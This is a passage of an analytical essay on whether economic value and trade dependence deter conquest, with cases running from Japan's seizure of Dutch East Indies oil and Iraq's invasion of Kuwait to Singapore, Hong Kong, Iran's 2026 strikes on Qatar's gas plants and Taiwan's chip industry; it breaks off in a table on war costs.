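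The Dutch East Indies produced 180,000 barrels of oil a day in 1940. Ten days after Germany invaded the Netherlands that May, Japan asked the colony to double its oil sales to 20,000 barrels a day, about a fifth of Japan's needs. Later that year a Japanese mission asked for 3.5 million tons. Time's *Japanese in Java* reported that the Dutch officials said they were a government, not a firm of oil merchants, and sent the mission to the oil companies.

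The companies sold Japan 1.8 million tons of oil, but no aviation gasoline. According to Time's *Porcupine Nest*, Britain had already contracted for the colony's entire output of high-octane fuel. Goralski and Freeburg describe the deal as 72,000 barrels a day for six months, which is also about 1.8 million tons. By their figures, it would have met roughly 70% of Japan's needs during those months.

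A second Japanese mission, under the diplomat Kenkichi Yoshizawa, then demanded that Japan take over all oil exploration in the colony and that production rise to meet Japan's entire civilian and military demand. The Dutch resisted. On 11 June 1941 the Japanese leadership decided to end the talks, although Yoshizawa had cabled that there was still room to negotiate. Foreign minister Yosuke Matsuoka had intended to sign a memorandum of understanding, but the military objected, according to JACAR's *The 29th Imperial General Headquarters and Government Liaison Conference*, a commentary on the minutes from Japan's historical archives.

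In July Japan occupied southern Indochina, which gave it bases for an attack on the Indies. The United States and Britain froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and the Dutch colony followed the next day, according to the chronology in *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*. American oil shipments to Japan stopped because US officials approved no licences for them. President Franklin Roosevelt had not ordered a complete oil embargo, and in late August he was still telling the Japanese ambassador that Japan might receive American oil.

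By September Japan had about 50 million barrels of oil in stock, enough for less than two years even at reduced consumption. Every month of waiting used up fuel that the navy would need in a war. Earlier that year, a War Ministry study had concluded that Japan would be better off fighting than enduring a trade cut-off, though it forecast extreme hardship if the war lasted more than two years.

Oil largely explains why Japan attacked the Indies, and why it did so that winter. It does not explain the war in China, which was the main reason the Americans had stopped selling. As late as 26 November, the Japanese government (1941) told its ambassador in Washington to seek 4 million tons of oil a year from the United States and another million from the Indies. Japan would still have bought the oil if it could, but the American government wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina first. This fits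 Copeland's theory, in which a dependent country turns to force once it expects trade to end.

The Dutch could do little to prevent Japan's invasion of the East Indies. Their government was in exile in London and could hardly keep supplying Japan after Britain and the United States had stopped. The colony was in most danger when its oil was most valuable to Japan, after Japan had lost its American supply.

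### What Japan recovered

Dutch and British forces tried to keep oil from the Japanese by destroying the facilities that produced it. In northern Borneo they had wrecked the oil installations by 9 December 1941, before any Japanese troops landed. At Balikpapan, on the island's east coast, Japanese envoys threatened reprisals if the Dutch did not surrender. The garrison of about 200 refused and sabotaged the oilfields. Japanese planners had expected demolitions and relied on surprise to limit them. In February 1942, for example, Japanese paratroopers landed near the refineries at Palembang in Sumatra.

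The damage varied. One Palembang refinery was running again within three months, another only in January 1943, and the one at Lutong in Borneo took more than two years to rebuild. In May 1942 an American submarine sank the liner *Taiyo Maru*, drowning 780 oil specialists on their way to the fields, which may have slowed repairs.

Demolition delayed Japan's use of the oilfields, but the Indies still produced 136,000 barrels a day in 1943, about three-quarters of their 1940 output. In November 1941, Japan had hoped to buy only about 100,000 barrels a day from the United States and the Indies together. But Japan's forces and others in the region used 96,000 of the 136,000 barrels, and only 40,000 a day went to Japan. By the end of 1944, American forces had sunk two-thirds of Japan's tanker fleet, and very little of the Indies' oil was reaching Japan.

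### Iran, 1941

Britain already controlled most of Iran's oil when British and Soviet troops invaded the country on 25 August 1941. The British government had bought a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1914, and the company's refinery at Abadan was one of the largest in the world. Britain wanted to be sure that Germany could not interrupt the supply. Iran was neutral but had close economic ties with Germany, and its ruler, Reza Shah, had not expelled the German nationals working there as quickly as the Allies demanded.

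The oil alone does not explain the timing of the invasion, since Abadan had been just as valuable in 1940, when Britain left Iran alone. Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 made Iran the best route for sending supplies to the Soviet army. A railway ran from the Persian Gulf almost to the Soviet border, but a neutral government could not openly let one side use it for war supplies.

The invaders got nearly everything they wanted. Iranian forces stopped fighting within days, the refinery kept working under its British managers, and Reza Shah abdicated in September in favour of his son. Abadan became even more important after Japan took the Indies. Goralski and Freeburg record that Allied warships that could no longer refuel in Dutch ports depended on emergency tanker runs from Abadan.

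Iran had no protector because Britain and the Soviet Union, the powers that most needed its oil and railway, were the ones invading. In a treaty of January 1942, they promised to respect Iran's independence and to leave within six months of the end of the war. Britain left on time, but Soviet troops stayed past the deadline while the Soviet government pressed Iran for an oil concession in the north. They left only in May 1946.

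### Kuwait, 1990

Iraq competed with Kuwait as an oil exporter, so it would have gained from higher prices if Kuwait had stopped producing. Importers around the world depended on Kuwaiti oil, but Iraq was not one of them, and their dependence gave it no economic reason of its own not to invade.

Iraq came out of its war with Iran in 1988 with large debts, some of them to Kuwait. By 1990 oil prices were falling. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were producing more than their quotas under OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and Kuwait refused Iraq's repeated requests to cancel its debts. The political scientist Emily Meierding studied Saddam Hussein's reasoning using records that American forces captured in Iraq in 2003. According to her *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* (2020), he wrongly believed that the United States was behind both the overproduction and the refusal, and meant to remove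 him from power. He concluded that he could survive only by conquering Kuwait.

Kuwait could have offered to cancel its loans to Iraq and cut oil production, which would have harmed it far less than losing the country. But if Saddam really believed Washington was directing the crisis, he had little reason to trust any concession from Kuwait.

Goralski and Freeburg give Iraq's proven reserves in the mid-1980s as 44 billion barrels and Kuwait's as 89 billion. Conquering Kuwait would have tripled Iraq's reserves and brought them close to Saudi Arabia's 169 billion.

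Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in August 1990 but earned almost nothing from Kuwait's oil. Within a week, the UN Security Council had banned trade with both Iraq and occupied Kuwait. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991, and the retreating troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Iraq later paid 52.4 billion dollars in compensation through a UN fund, finishing in 2022.

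The oil that Iraq wanted was also a reason for the coalition to fight. In *Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021), Emma Ashford argues that American leaders feared a jump in oil prices would damage the economy. They also wanted to protect Saudi Arabia and to stop one UN member from annexing another.

American policy before Iraq's invasion may not have looked like a promise to defend Kuwait. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter said the United States would repel any attempt by an "outside force" to control the Persian Gulf. He was warning the Soviet Union, and Iraq was itself a Gulf state. Iraq occupied Kuwait for seven months before the coalition freed it.

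### Do states go to war for oil?

In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), Meierding argues that countries do not start major wars to acquire oil. She examined 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory known or believed to contain oil or gas. In more than 85% of them, oil was not really a motive. About 20 were minor clashes over oil, mostly without deaths, and none of those grew into a larger war.

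Meierding classifies Japan's attack on the Indies as an "oil campaign", meaning an attack for oil within a war that had begun for other reasons. She classifies Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as the only "oil gambit" in her data, meaning a seizure of oil for a broader political purpose. She argues that oil wars are rare because a conqueror faces four obstacles. The Indies and Kuwait show how much each obstacle mattered in practice.

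| Obstacle | Dutch East Indies | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to wells and refineries | Delayed production by months or years | Came mainly from Iraq's own retreating army |
| Cost of occupation | Did not prevent production | Too short an occupation to tell |
| Retaliation by other countries | Cut the sea route to Japan | Stopped oil sales, then ended the occupation |
| Reluctance of foreign companies to invest | Japan used its own technicians | Too short an occupation to tell |

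Retaliation did the most to defeat both conquests, but the prospect of it did not prevent either invasion. This is reassuring for a weak state only if powerful countries are willing to retaliate on its behalf.

Ashford objects that under Meierding's categories, no war could count as an oil war. Jeff Colgan, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that Japan's attack should count as one because it brought new countries into the conflict and greatly enlarged it. Meierding replies that she is asking whether oil makes countries start wars. If it only redirects wars already under way, she argues, governments that want to prevent war should concentrate on other causes. Her reply is fair for a study of how wars begin, but it made little difference to the Dutch colony that Japan was already at war with China.

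The distinction is harder to maintain for Kuwait. Karam and colleagues note that Meierding herself acknowledges the invasion as a "plausible candidate" for a true oil war, although she thinks Saddam acted mainly out of fear for his regime. But without oil, Kuwait could not have lent Iraq so much money or pushed down the price of Iraq's exports, and conquering it would not have eased Iraq's debts. Saddam may have wanted the oil only to survive, but he is unlikely to have invaded if Kuwait had had none.

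A narrower version of Meierding's claim holds, which is that countries at peace rarely start a major war just to take oil they could buy. The danger is greater when the attacker is already at war, or close to financial collapse, and thinks trade can no longer solve its problem. This is compatible with the statistical link between conflict and oil near borders, because most of the hostilities in that study were far smaller than wars.

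### How much an occupier can extract from an industrial economy

The German occupation of Western Europe is the main evidence against the idea that countries that live by skilled work are safer from invasion than oil exporters. It is central to Liberman's argument that ruthless conquerors can exploit industrial societies.

France had the second-largest economy on the continent, and Germany took more than a quarter of its GDP each year in occupation payments, according to White in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*. Germany charged the French government for the occupation, the government raised the money at home, and the Germans spent it on French goods and labour. Germany did not have to run French factories itself, and most firms kept their owners and managers. White attributes the steady flow of resources to the collaboration of the remaining French elite and the passivity of most of the population.

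France's payments, a quarter of GDP for four years, added up to about one year's output. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) compares this with the reparations Germany paid after the First World War, which came to 83% of one year's GDP between 1923 and 1931. It reports that the economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White think France's payments were probably the most that anyone can extract from a state left intact. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* estimates that the payments required the French to consume 16% less for twenty years. Forced labour in Germany and controls on wages and prices added to the burden.

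According to Times Higher Education, Liberman estimates that, overall, an unwilling vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. He argues that modern economies can be easier to exploit than poor ones because they give an occupier more ways to coerce people and the population stronger reasons to cooperate. Conquest was less profitable when the occupier was unwilling to be ruthless or did not expect to stay long.

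Germany never fully controlled the economies it occupied. In the Netherlands, farmers hid much of what they grew, and clandestine production came to about 20–25% of agricultural output. Germany's conquests also helped to create the coalition that defeated it, an effect that figures for occupation payments leave out. But a country cannot rely on such a coalition for protection, because it may be occupied for years before it is liberated, as France was for four years.

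The French case shows that an educated workforce and complex industry are not enough to make conquest unprofitable. It is weaker evidence about modern chip factories, which depend on foreign suppliers far more than most French firms did in 1940.

### Pressure over resources in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine's minerals became part of its bargaining with the United States, its most important protector. In late 2024 the Ukrainian government offered to develop them jointly with its allies, hoping to give those allies a stake in Ukraine's survival. In February 2025 President Donald Trump said he wanted $500 billion worth of rare earths in return for American aid.

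The agreement the two governments signed on 30 April 2025 was much milder. It set up a joint investment fund, and Ukraine pays half of the state's revenue from new resource licences into it. Ukraine kept ownership of its minerals and did not have to repay earlier aid, but the agreement did not commit the United States to defending Ukraine. The United States had suspended military aid for about a week in March, but that followed a public quarrel over peace talks with Russia, so the suspension is weak evidence of coercion over minerals in particular.

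Trump also wanted Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, and in January 2025 he refused to rule out using force to get it. That month Mike Waltz, his incoming national security adviser, said the issue was critical minerals and natural resources, but in December 2025 Trump said he wanted the island for national security, not minerals. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries over the dispute, then withdrew the threat and said he would not use force.

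Minerals are a poor explanation for why the United States would want to own Greenland, because foreign companies can already apply for licences to mine there. Security is a similarly weak explanation, because the United States has had military rights on the island since 1951 under a treaty with Denmark.

On 3 January 2026 American troops captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug charges. Trump said that the United States would "run" the country for a time and that American oil companies would invest there. Weeks earlier he had ordered a blockade of US-sanctioned oil tankers and demanded the return of oil and other assets that he said Venezuela had stolen. Oil was therefore a stated aim, along with stopping drug trafficking and removing a hostile leader.

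The United States was not short of oil, having been the world's largest producer since 2018, and its own sanctions were the main limit on its purchases from Venezuela. It did not annex the oilfields. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government, and Trump announced that her government would hand over 30 to 50 million barrels for sale, with the proceeds under his control. Getting much more oil would require heavy investment. At a White House meeting on 9 January, the head of ExxonMobil called Venezuela "uninvestable" under its existing laws. This difficulty in attracting investment is the fourth of Meierding's obstacles.

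## Singapore, Hong Kong and the Gulf states as trade hubs

Singapore has no oilfields or mines for an invader to seize. It earns its living largely as a trade hub that ships, planes and money pass through on their way elsewhere. A large container ship from Europe may stop there to unload boxes bound for a dozen smaller Asian ports, and local ships carry them the rest of the way. The large ship can refuel in port, and nearby banks can finance the cargo, insurers can cover it and courts can settle disputes about it.

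A conqueror of a trade hub would keep its location, docks and cranes, but shipping lines could call at another port, and merchants would avoid signing contracts under courts they no longer trusted. Most of a hub's value therefore depends on the cooperation of the people who use it, as a financial centre's does. The exception is a good harbour, which is as useful to a foreign navy after conquest as before.

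A hub also has many customers, so none can ruin it by leaving. This makes it less exposed to the trade pressure that Hirschman described, but it also gives each customer little reason to defend the hub. Suppose that 100 countries would each lose 1 a year if a hub closed, because they would have to use a slightly worse one, and that defending it would cost 20 a year. Together they would gain 80 by defending it, but a country that did so alone would lose 19, so each would rather leave the job to the others.

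### Singapore's strategy of interdependence

Malaysia expelled Singapore in August 1965, leaving it an independent city without enough water for its people. Indonesia was still waging an undeclared war against both countries. Two months later, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew said the country should persuade the major powers that, even if they had no interest in helping Singapore, it was "at least in their interests not to have us go worse". The Edge Singapore, which quotes the speech, also records Lee's qualification that "in the last resort, it is power which decides what happens".

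The foreign minister, S. Rajaratnam, developed the economic side of this argument in a speech to the Singapore Press Club on 6 February 1972. Many people had expected the country to collapse. According to Mothership's *After separation, many said that S'pore wouldn't make it* (2025), Rajaratnam replied that Singapore was becoming a "global city" with the world as its hinterland. He said it would survive because of "a relationship of interdependence in the rapidly expanding global economic system". In the decade before 1970, the number of ships calling at Singapore more than doubled and their cargo trebled.

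In a speech quoted by Heng (2012), Rajaratnam warned that powerful foreign companies bring "grave political and economic dangers" to weak countries, but he thought that staying out of the world economy would mean "certain death". He also thought Singapore would collapse if the global system did, but considered that unlikely. Half a century later, the former prime minister Lee Hsien Loong sounded less confident. He said in *SM Lee Hsien Loong at the Chatham House Dialogue* (Lee, 2025) that the American-led global order had "come a long way towards unravelling".

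The 1972 speech mainly explained how Singapore could make a living, and the argument for deterrence is less direct. If companies from many countries depend on the port, their governments have some reason to oppose anyone who disrupts it.

Singapore has pursued the strategy extensively. Its trade is now worth more than three times its GDP. In 2025 its port handled about 44.7 million standard containers, more than any other port except Shanghai, and most of them were being transferred between ships on the way to other ports. It also sells more ship fuel than any other port.

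Even so, Lee Kuan Yew did not believe Singapore was indispensable. In *The Fundamentals of Singapore's Foreign Policy* (2009), he said that small countries "perform no vital or irreplaceable functions in the international system". Developed countries could always invest in Singapore's larger neighbours instead, so Singapore had to keep finding new ways to be relevant.

### Why Singapore also built an army

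Singapore introduced conscription in 1967, the year Britain announced that it would withdraw its forces. Those forces were Singapore's main defence and employed about 20,000 people, according to the blog post *Rajaratnam's Vision for Singapore as a Global City* (2022). In 1968 Britain brought the withdrawal forward to 1971. Singapore acquired tanks in 1969, when Malaysia had none. Its leaders wanted it to be a "poisoned shrimp", small enough to swallow but harmful to anyone who did.

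Nearly all young Singaporean men still do about two years of national service. The government planned to spend 23.4 billion Singapore dollars on defence in 2025, or about 3% of GDP. In a 2009 lecture, Lee called the armed forces "an insurance in an uncertain world".

Singapore also gave foreign forces reasons to stay nearby. In 1971 it joined Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia in an arrangement to consult one another if anyone attacked Singapore or Malaysia. Since 1990 it has let American forces use its air and naval facilities, under an agreement that now runs to 2035. Goh (2014), in *Transcript of speech by Emeritus Senior Minister Goh Chok Tong*, describes the principle as "places, not bases", meaning that the Americans have this access without a base of their own.

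Singapore's government did not want to depend on one protector. *South East Asia and The Great Powers* (Rajaratnam, 1976) compares great powers to suns whose gravity pulls on smaller planets. When there are several suns, their pulls partly cancel out and the planets can steer more freely. Rajaratnam therefore wanted the United States to stay in Southeast Asia after its defeat in Vietnam, because otherwise the Soviet Union might dominate the region. He admitted that great powers might stir up conflicts between small states, and that countries buying modern weapons become "hostages of the main supplier", who can refuse to send spare parts. Singapore relied less on British protection once it built an army, but it began to depend on foreign arms makers.

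### Whether the port or the army kept Singapore safe

Throughout its history as a state, Singapore has had both a busy port and the protection of British troops or its own army, so its survival does not show whether trade or defence mattered. RANE's *Reflecting on the Life of Lee Kuan Yew* (2015) adds a third possibility, that Singapore's position on the Malacca Strait made it valuable to neighbours and foreign powers whatever its government did.

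A period when the port's importance changed but the army's strength did not would help show whether the port protects Singapore. In 2000 the shipping company Maersk moved its regional hub from Singapore to a new Malaysian port nearby, and Evergreen, another large customer, followed two years later. Singapore does not seem to have become less safe, but it soon won other business, so this is weak evidence about how a lasting decline in the port would affect its safety.

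Comparisons with other small states have a similar problem. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, but East Timor had no important port, almost no army and no protector, so the case does not show which of these would have saved it.

The most useful evidence would be Malaysian or Indonesian records of a plan to invade Singapore and the reasons for dropping it, like the German papers on Switzerland. If neither government seriously considered an invasion after Indonesia ended its undeclared war in 1966, the port and the army had little to deter. But the army, the port or the foreign forces may be why neither government considered it, and documents might not record that.

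Singapore's earlier history counts against relying on trade or a foreign naval base for protection. It was already a major port and Britain's main naval base in the region when Japan captured it on 15 February 1942, and about 80,000 British, Indian, Australian and local troops surrendered. Hong Kong had fallen on 25 December 1941, as Mark recounts in *The Vulnerability of Hong Kong*. Japan had little trade left to lose after the asset freeze of July 1941. It wanted the harbour and control of the sea route to the Dutch East Indies, and it could take both by force.

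### Why China left Hong Kong alone

Hong Kong is a better case for isolating the effect of usefulness, because Britain could not have defended the colony against China for long. In October 1949 the Chinese Communist army took the neighbouring province and stopped at the border. Dong (1991), in *The Principles and Flexibility in China's External Relations*, notes that people at the time thought China could take Hong Kong within days. China could also have blockaded the colony or organised an uprising by its supporters there. It did none of these, although its leaders regarded the treaties that gave Hong Kong to Britain as a national humiliation.

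The CIA's *Factors Affecting the Status of Hong Kong (to September 1950)* (1949) predicted that if Britain denied China recognition or the use of Hong Kong's economic facilities, China would be more likely to respond with subversion than with an armed attack.

China's policy towards Hong Kong was "long-term consideration and full utilisation", as Lui translates the slogan in *When the Time is Ripe*. Hong Kong earned money for China and gave it a point of contact with countries outside the Soviet bloc. During the American-led trade embargo of the 1950s, China also used Hong Kong to obtain goods it could not buy openly, as Chen (2015) stresses. By the early 1970s China earned about a third of its foreign exchange through the colony. A Newsweek report of December 1971, preserved in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International future of Hong Kong* (1971), concluded that Hong Kong was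 apparently "too important economically" for China to move against it. Much of this income came from Hong Kong's position outside China's economic system, just as Germany could use the Swiss franc only because Switzerland was independent.

China had other reasons for restraint. An attack would have meant war with Britain and perhaps with the United States. In the late 1950s those two governments briefly had a joint working group on defending Hong Kong. The colony also gave China leverage over British policy. In the mid-1950s the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, pointedly asked a British diplomat whether relations would suffer if China changed its attitude to Hong Kong. China also tolerated Portuguese rule in Macao, which was far less useful to it. This may mean that trade was not the decisive reason in either place, or that China feared that seizing Macao would cause panic in Hong Kong.

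The events of 1967 are better evidence that usefulness protected Hong Kong, because the colony survived when ideological pressure to take it was strongest. China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, local communists were rioting in Hong Kong, and Britain had drawn up an evacuation plan. According to *Underground Front* (Loh, 2018), Zhou Enlai did his best to protect the colony because he believed it was still useful to the party.

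### What happened in 1997 and 2020

Britain held most of Hong Kong's land, the New Territories, on a lease that expired in 1997. In 1971 Zhou Enlai said that China did not intend to take Hong Kong back before then. When the British governor raised the lease with Deng Xiaoping in 1979, Deng said that investors should "put their hearts at ease" but that any solution had to treat Hong Kong as part of China. After two years of negotiations, the two governments agreed in 1984 that China would take over on 1 July 1997. China promised a high degree of autonomy and said that Hong Kong's capitalist system and way of life would stay the same for 50 years.

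Hong Kong was still economically useful to China when China decided to recover it. Loh dates the decision to the end of 1981, when China wanted Hong Kong's capital and business knowledge for its economic reforms. In 1997 Hong Kong's GDP equalled about 18% of mainland China's. This economic value did not prevent the change of sovereignty, but it helps to explain why China promised so much autonomy, since China expected to gain the territory and keep most of the income.

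As the mainland grew, Hong Kong's GDP fell as a share of the mainland's, to about 10% by 2003 and about 2% by 2020. Loh notes that China's dependence on Hong Kong as a gateway for trade and capital has "dropped significantly". In 2003 the Hong Kong government withdrew a national security bill after large protests. On 30 June 2020, after even larger protests the year before, Beijing imposed a national security law without going through Hong Kong's legislature. In 2021 Beijing cut the number of directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90.

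Beijing took control after Hong Kong had become less important to China's economy, but that decline may not be the reason. The protests of 2019 challenged the party's authority far more than those of 2003, and some protesters wanted independence. China might have imposed the national security law even if Hong Kong's economy had still been 18% the size of its own.

Beijing also kept the parts of Hong Kong's system that made money. The city still has its own currency, free movement of capital and separate commercial courts. In 2025, companies raised more money by listing on its stock exchange than on any other. Investors evidently cared less about elections than about being able to take their money out.

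Hong Kong's usefulness probably helped it stay outside Chinese rule for 48 years after 1949. It also gave Hong Kong some autonomy, mostly in areas that Beijing found profitable. It protected political freedom much less, which China did not need from Hong Kong and came to see as a threat.

### Iran's attacks on Qatar in 2026

China benefited most from Hong Kong and was also the main threat to it. Iran gained much less from Qatar, whose most valuable export is liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas chilled to a liquid for shipping. Iran did not need this gas because it shares an enormous field with Qatar and has plenty of its own.

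The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 2 March Iran attacked energy plants in the Qatari industrial cities of Ras Laffan and Mesaieed, according to MEED's *Qatar and Iran's LNG and gas assets suffer severe attacks*. The state company, QatarEnergy, stopped all production of liquefied natural gas (LNG). Two days later it declared force majeure, which suspends a supplier's obligations when events outside its control prevent delivery. Qatar had been supplying about 20% of the world's LNG. The National's *QatarEnergy declares force majeure after Iran attacks halt supply* (2026) reported that European gas prices rose by 52% after the attack on Ras Laffan.

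The lasting damage came on 18 and 19 March, when Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan. Israel had bombed South Pars, the Iranian side of the shared gas field, and Iran had warned that it would strike oil and gas facilities across the Gulf in response, according to Offshore Energy's *QatarEnergy* (2026). The missiles injured nobody, but they damaged two of Qatar's 14 LNG production units and one of its two plants for turning gas into liquid fuels. QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, told Reuters that the country had lost 17% of its LNG export capacity and an estimated 20 billion dollars a year in revenue (*Iran Attack Wipes Out 17% of Qatar's LNG Capacity*, 2026). The company expected repairs to take three to five years.

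On these figures, the damaged units alone had supplied about 3% of the world's LNG. Their customers included companies in Italy, Belgium, South Korea and China. The halt also affected the supply of helium, which Qatar extracts from its gas and which chipmakers need. One consultant estimated that the world could lose about 11% of its helium supply in 2026, according to Industrial Info's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts* (2026).

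Even the undamaged plants could not export normally, because Qatar's LNG ships have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Normally, about a fifth of the oil the world consumes takes the same route. Muggah (2026) argues in *How war in the Middle East has exposed the vulnerability* that such a chokepoint matters mainly because users lack substitutes, and that it can do harm without closing completely if shippers come to see it as unreliable.

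### Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Doha as air hubs

Airlines had made Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Doha the main connecting points between Europe, Asia and Africa. The war forced Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to close some or all of their airspace. Caixin's *Middle East Conflict Chokes Global Shipping, Aviation* (2026) reports that the three big local airlines together lost nearly a billion dollars in the first two weeks. By 15 April, Emirates of Dubai was running 68.7% of its pre-war operations, Etihad of Abu Dhabi 60.5% and Qatar Airways 53.2%.

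Some of the traffic quickly went elsewhere. By mid-March, cargo flights from Hong Kong to Istanbul were at 141% of their normal level and those to Baku at 193%, while cargo traffic through Doha had shrunk. Singapore and several Chinese cities gained passengers. Analysts quoted by Caixin still thought the Gulf hubs' location would make them hard to replace, but that much depended on how long the war lasted. Airlines could reroute a flight within days, while Qatar's gas customers had to compete for a limited supply from other producers.

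### Whether dependence restrained Iran

The world's dependence on Qatari gas did not stop Iran from attacking the plants. The damage even hurt supplies to China, by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil. ExxonMobil, an American company, owned about a third of each damaged LNG unit, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran attacks wipe out 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity*. But a foreign owner's stake offers little protection when its home country is already at war with the attacker.

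Dependence probably made the plants more attractive targets. Iran could not match American and Israeli air power, but higher energy prices gave other governments a reason to press for an end to the war. Retaliation for the bombing of South Pars can explain the strikes of 18 and 19 March, but not those of 2 March, which came before the bombing. Qatar also hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, so Iran would have had a military reason to attack Qatar even if Qatar had exported nothing.

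Twelve of the 14 LNG units escaped serious damage. Iran may have held back, but good air defences or inaccurate missiles would have had the same result.

The United States, Qatar's main protector, had helped to start the war. It is a large LNG exporter itself and did not need Qatari gas. The importers that needed the gas most could not stop the fighting, so their dependence gave Qatar no control over the war.

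Iran's aims also differed from Iraq's in 1990, when Iraq wanted to keep the Kuwaiti oil industry it seized. An attacker that wants to hurt an industry's customers succeeds by stopping production, and the harm is greatest when those customers have no other supplier.

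## Whether Taiwan's chip industry deters China

Iran could attack Qatar's gas plants without running short of gas itself. China would find it harder to attack Taiwan without hurting its own factories, because China buys about half of the chips Taiwan exports. But American export controls have cut China off from many of the best chips, while American companies need more and more of them for AI. China may be changing from a customer that needs Taiwan's plants into a rival that would gain if they stopped production.

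### What share of advanced chips Taiwan makes

Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which AI requires, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Logic chips do calculations, while memory chips store data and come mostly from other countries. The figure is based on where chips are manufactured, since American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. In January 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put Taiwan's share of "high-end chips" at 97%, Hürriyet Daily News reported. That is slightly above industry estimates, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*.

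Broader definitions of advanced chips give Taiwan a smaller share. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) calls logic chips below 10 nanometres "advanced" and those at 5 nanometres or below "leading-edge".

| What the figure counts | Year | Taiwan's share |
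|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing capacity below 10 nanometres | About 2020 | 92% |
| The same, in later figures | 2022 | 69% |
| Contract manufacturing capacity at 7 nanometres and below | 2023 | Nearly 80% |
| Contract manufacturing capacity at 16 nanometres and below | 2023 | 68% |
| The most advanced logic chips | 2026 | About 90% |

The first two rows use data from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the second as reported by Tom's Hardware. The next two use data from the research firm TrendForce, reported in I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*. South Korea's share rises from 8% in the first row to 31% in the second, so the 90% share that people quote for Taiwan today can hold only for a narrower group of chips, such as the processors in AI data centres.

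Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts TSMC's share of contract chipmakers' revenue at 72.5%, compared with 5.4% for SMIC, a Chinese competitor. TSMC's share includes revenue from older chips and from its foreign plants, so it does not measure Taiwan's share of advanced production.

### How much China still buys

The first part of the silicon shield argument is that China holds back from attacking Taiwan because it needs the island's chips. China bought 53.8% of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, down from 61.2% in 2020, according to ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion*. These purchases overstate China's own consumption because factories in China put many of the chips into phones and computers for export, but losing the chips would still idle those factories.

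Estimates of the share of its chips that China makes itself differ widely. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) cites 6% for 2020, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* gives about 16%, and ISDP reports 40% for 2022. Part of the gap arises because only some counts include foreign-owned factories in China. By any of these estimates, China still imported most of its chips. The Council puts its chip imports from all suppliers at more than $400 billion a year.

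China depends on Taiwan for the chips that train AI models much less than it would like to, because the US government has restricted their sale to China since 2022, even when a Taiwanese factory makes them. The US loosened the rules in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) reports that the government later cleared sales to around ten Chinese companies.

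Washington can stop Taiwan's chip sales to China at any time, so they give China little reason to keep the peace with Taiwan. In Copeland's theory, the sales would deter China only if its leaders expected them to continue, and the rules have changed too often for them to expect that. China is also becoming less dependent on Taiwan for cheaper, older chips, because Chinese makers have begun to outcompete Taiwanese ones in China.

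### Chips and China's claim to the island

China's Communist government has claimed Taiwan since 1949, decades before TSMC opened in 1987. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China would want the island just as much if it were a poor farming society. In December 2021, China's Taiwan Affairs Office published an article saying that the country's pursuit of reunification was "definitely not for TSMC". *Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 Chinese military text, treats Taiwan as a core interest that leaves no "room to maneuver".

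Such statements are weak evidence, because a government that feared losing the chips would have good reason to hide it. Past behaviour is a better guide, and earlier Chinese leaders spoke of waiting for Taiwan when they had no worries about semiconductors. Mao Zedong told the American diplomat Henry Kissinger in 1975 that China could wait a hundred years for Taiwan, which was "not wantable" because so many counter-revolutionaries lived there. In 1984 Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, spoke of waiting a hundred years or even a thousand.

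China also lacked the means to invade for most of that time. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, McKinney says that from the mid-1950s until about 2004, Taiwanese and American forces would have sunk an invasion fleet in the strait. Chips could have been the deciding factor only in the roughly two decades since, when China also had to consider American intervention, sanctions and the chance of military failure.

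China's dependence on Taiwan's chips has not stopped it from putting pressure on Taiwan short of war. ISDP dates the recent rise in tension to 2016, when Taiwan elected a party that rejects Beijing's account of "one China". The pressure grew while China was taking about three-fifths of Taiwan's chip exports, so it seems to follow politics in Taipei more closely than the chip trade. McKinney reads a 2021 Communist Party resolution as replacing Deng's open-ended timetable for unification with a target of 2049. If that reading is right, the chip industry would have to deter leaders who are less willing to wait.

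Wargames suggest that China also has a military reason not to invade. In a wargame that the think tank CSIS published in January 2023, players simulated a Chinese invasion 24 times under different assumptions. China failed to conquer Taiwan in most of the games, though the United States and Japan usually lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. A Chinese general who expected that result would advise against an invasion even if Taiwan made no chips.

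In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated the cost of a war that drew in the United States and, separately, of a Chinese blockade. The estimates combine the loss of Taiwan's chips with broken trade links and a shock to financial markets.

| Economy | GDP lost in the first year of a war | GDP lost in the first year of a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12% |
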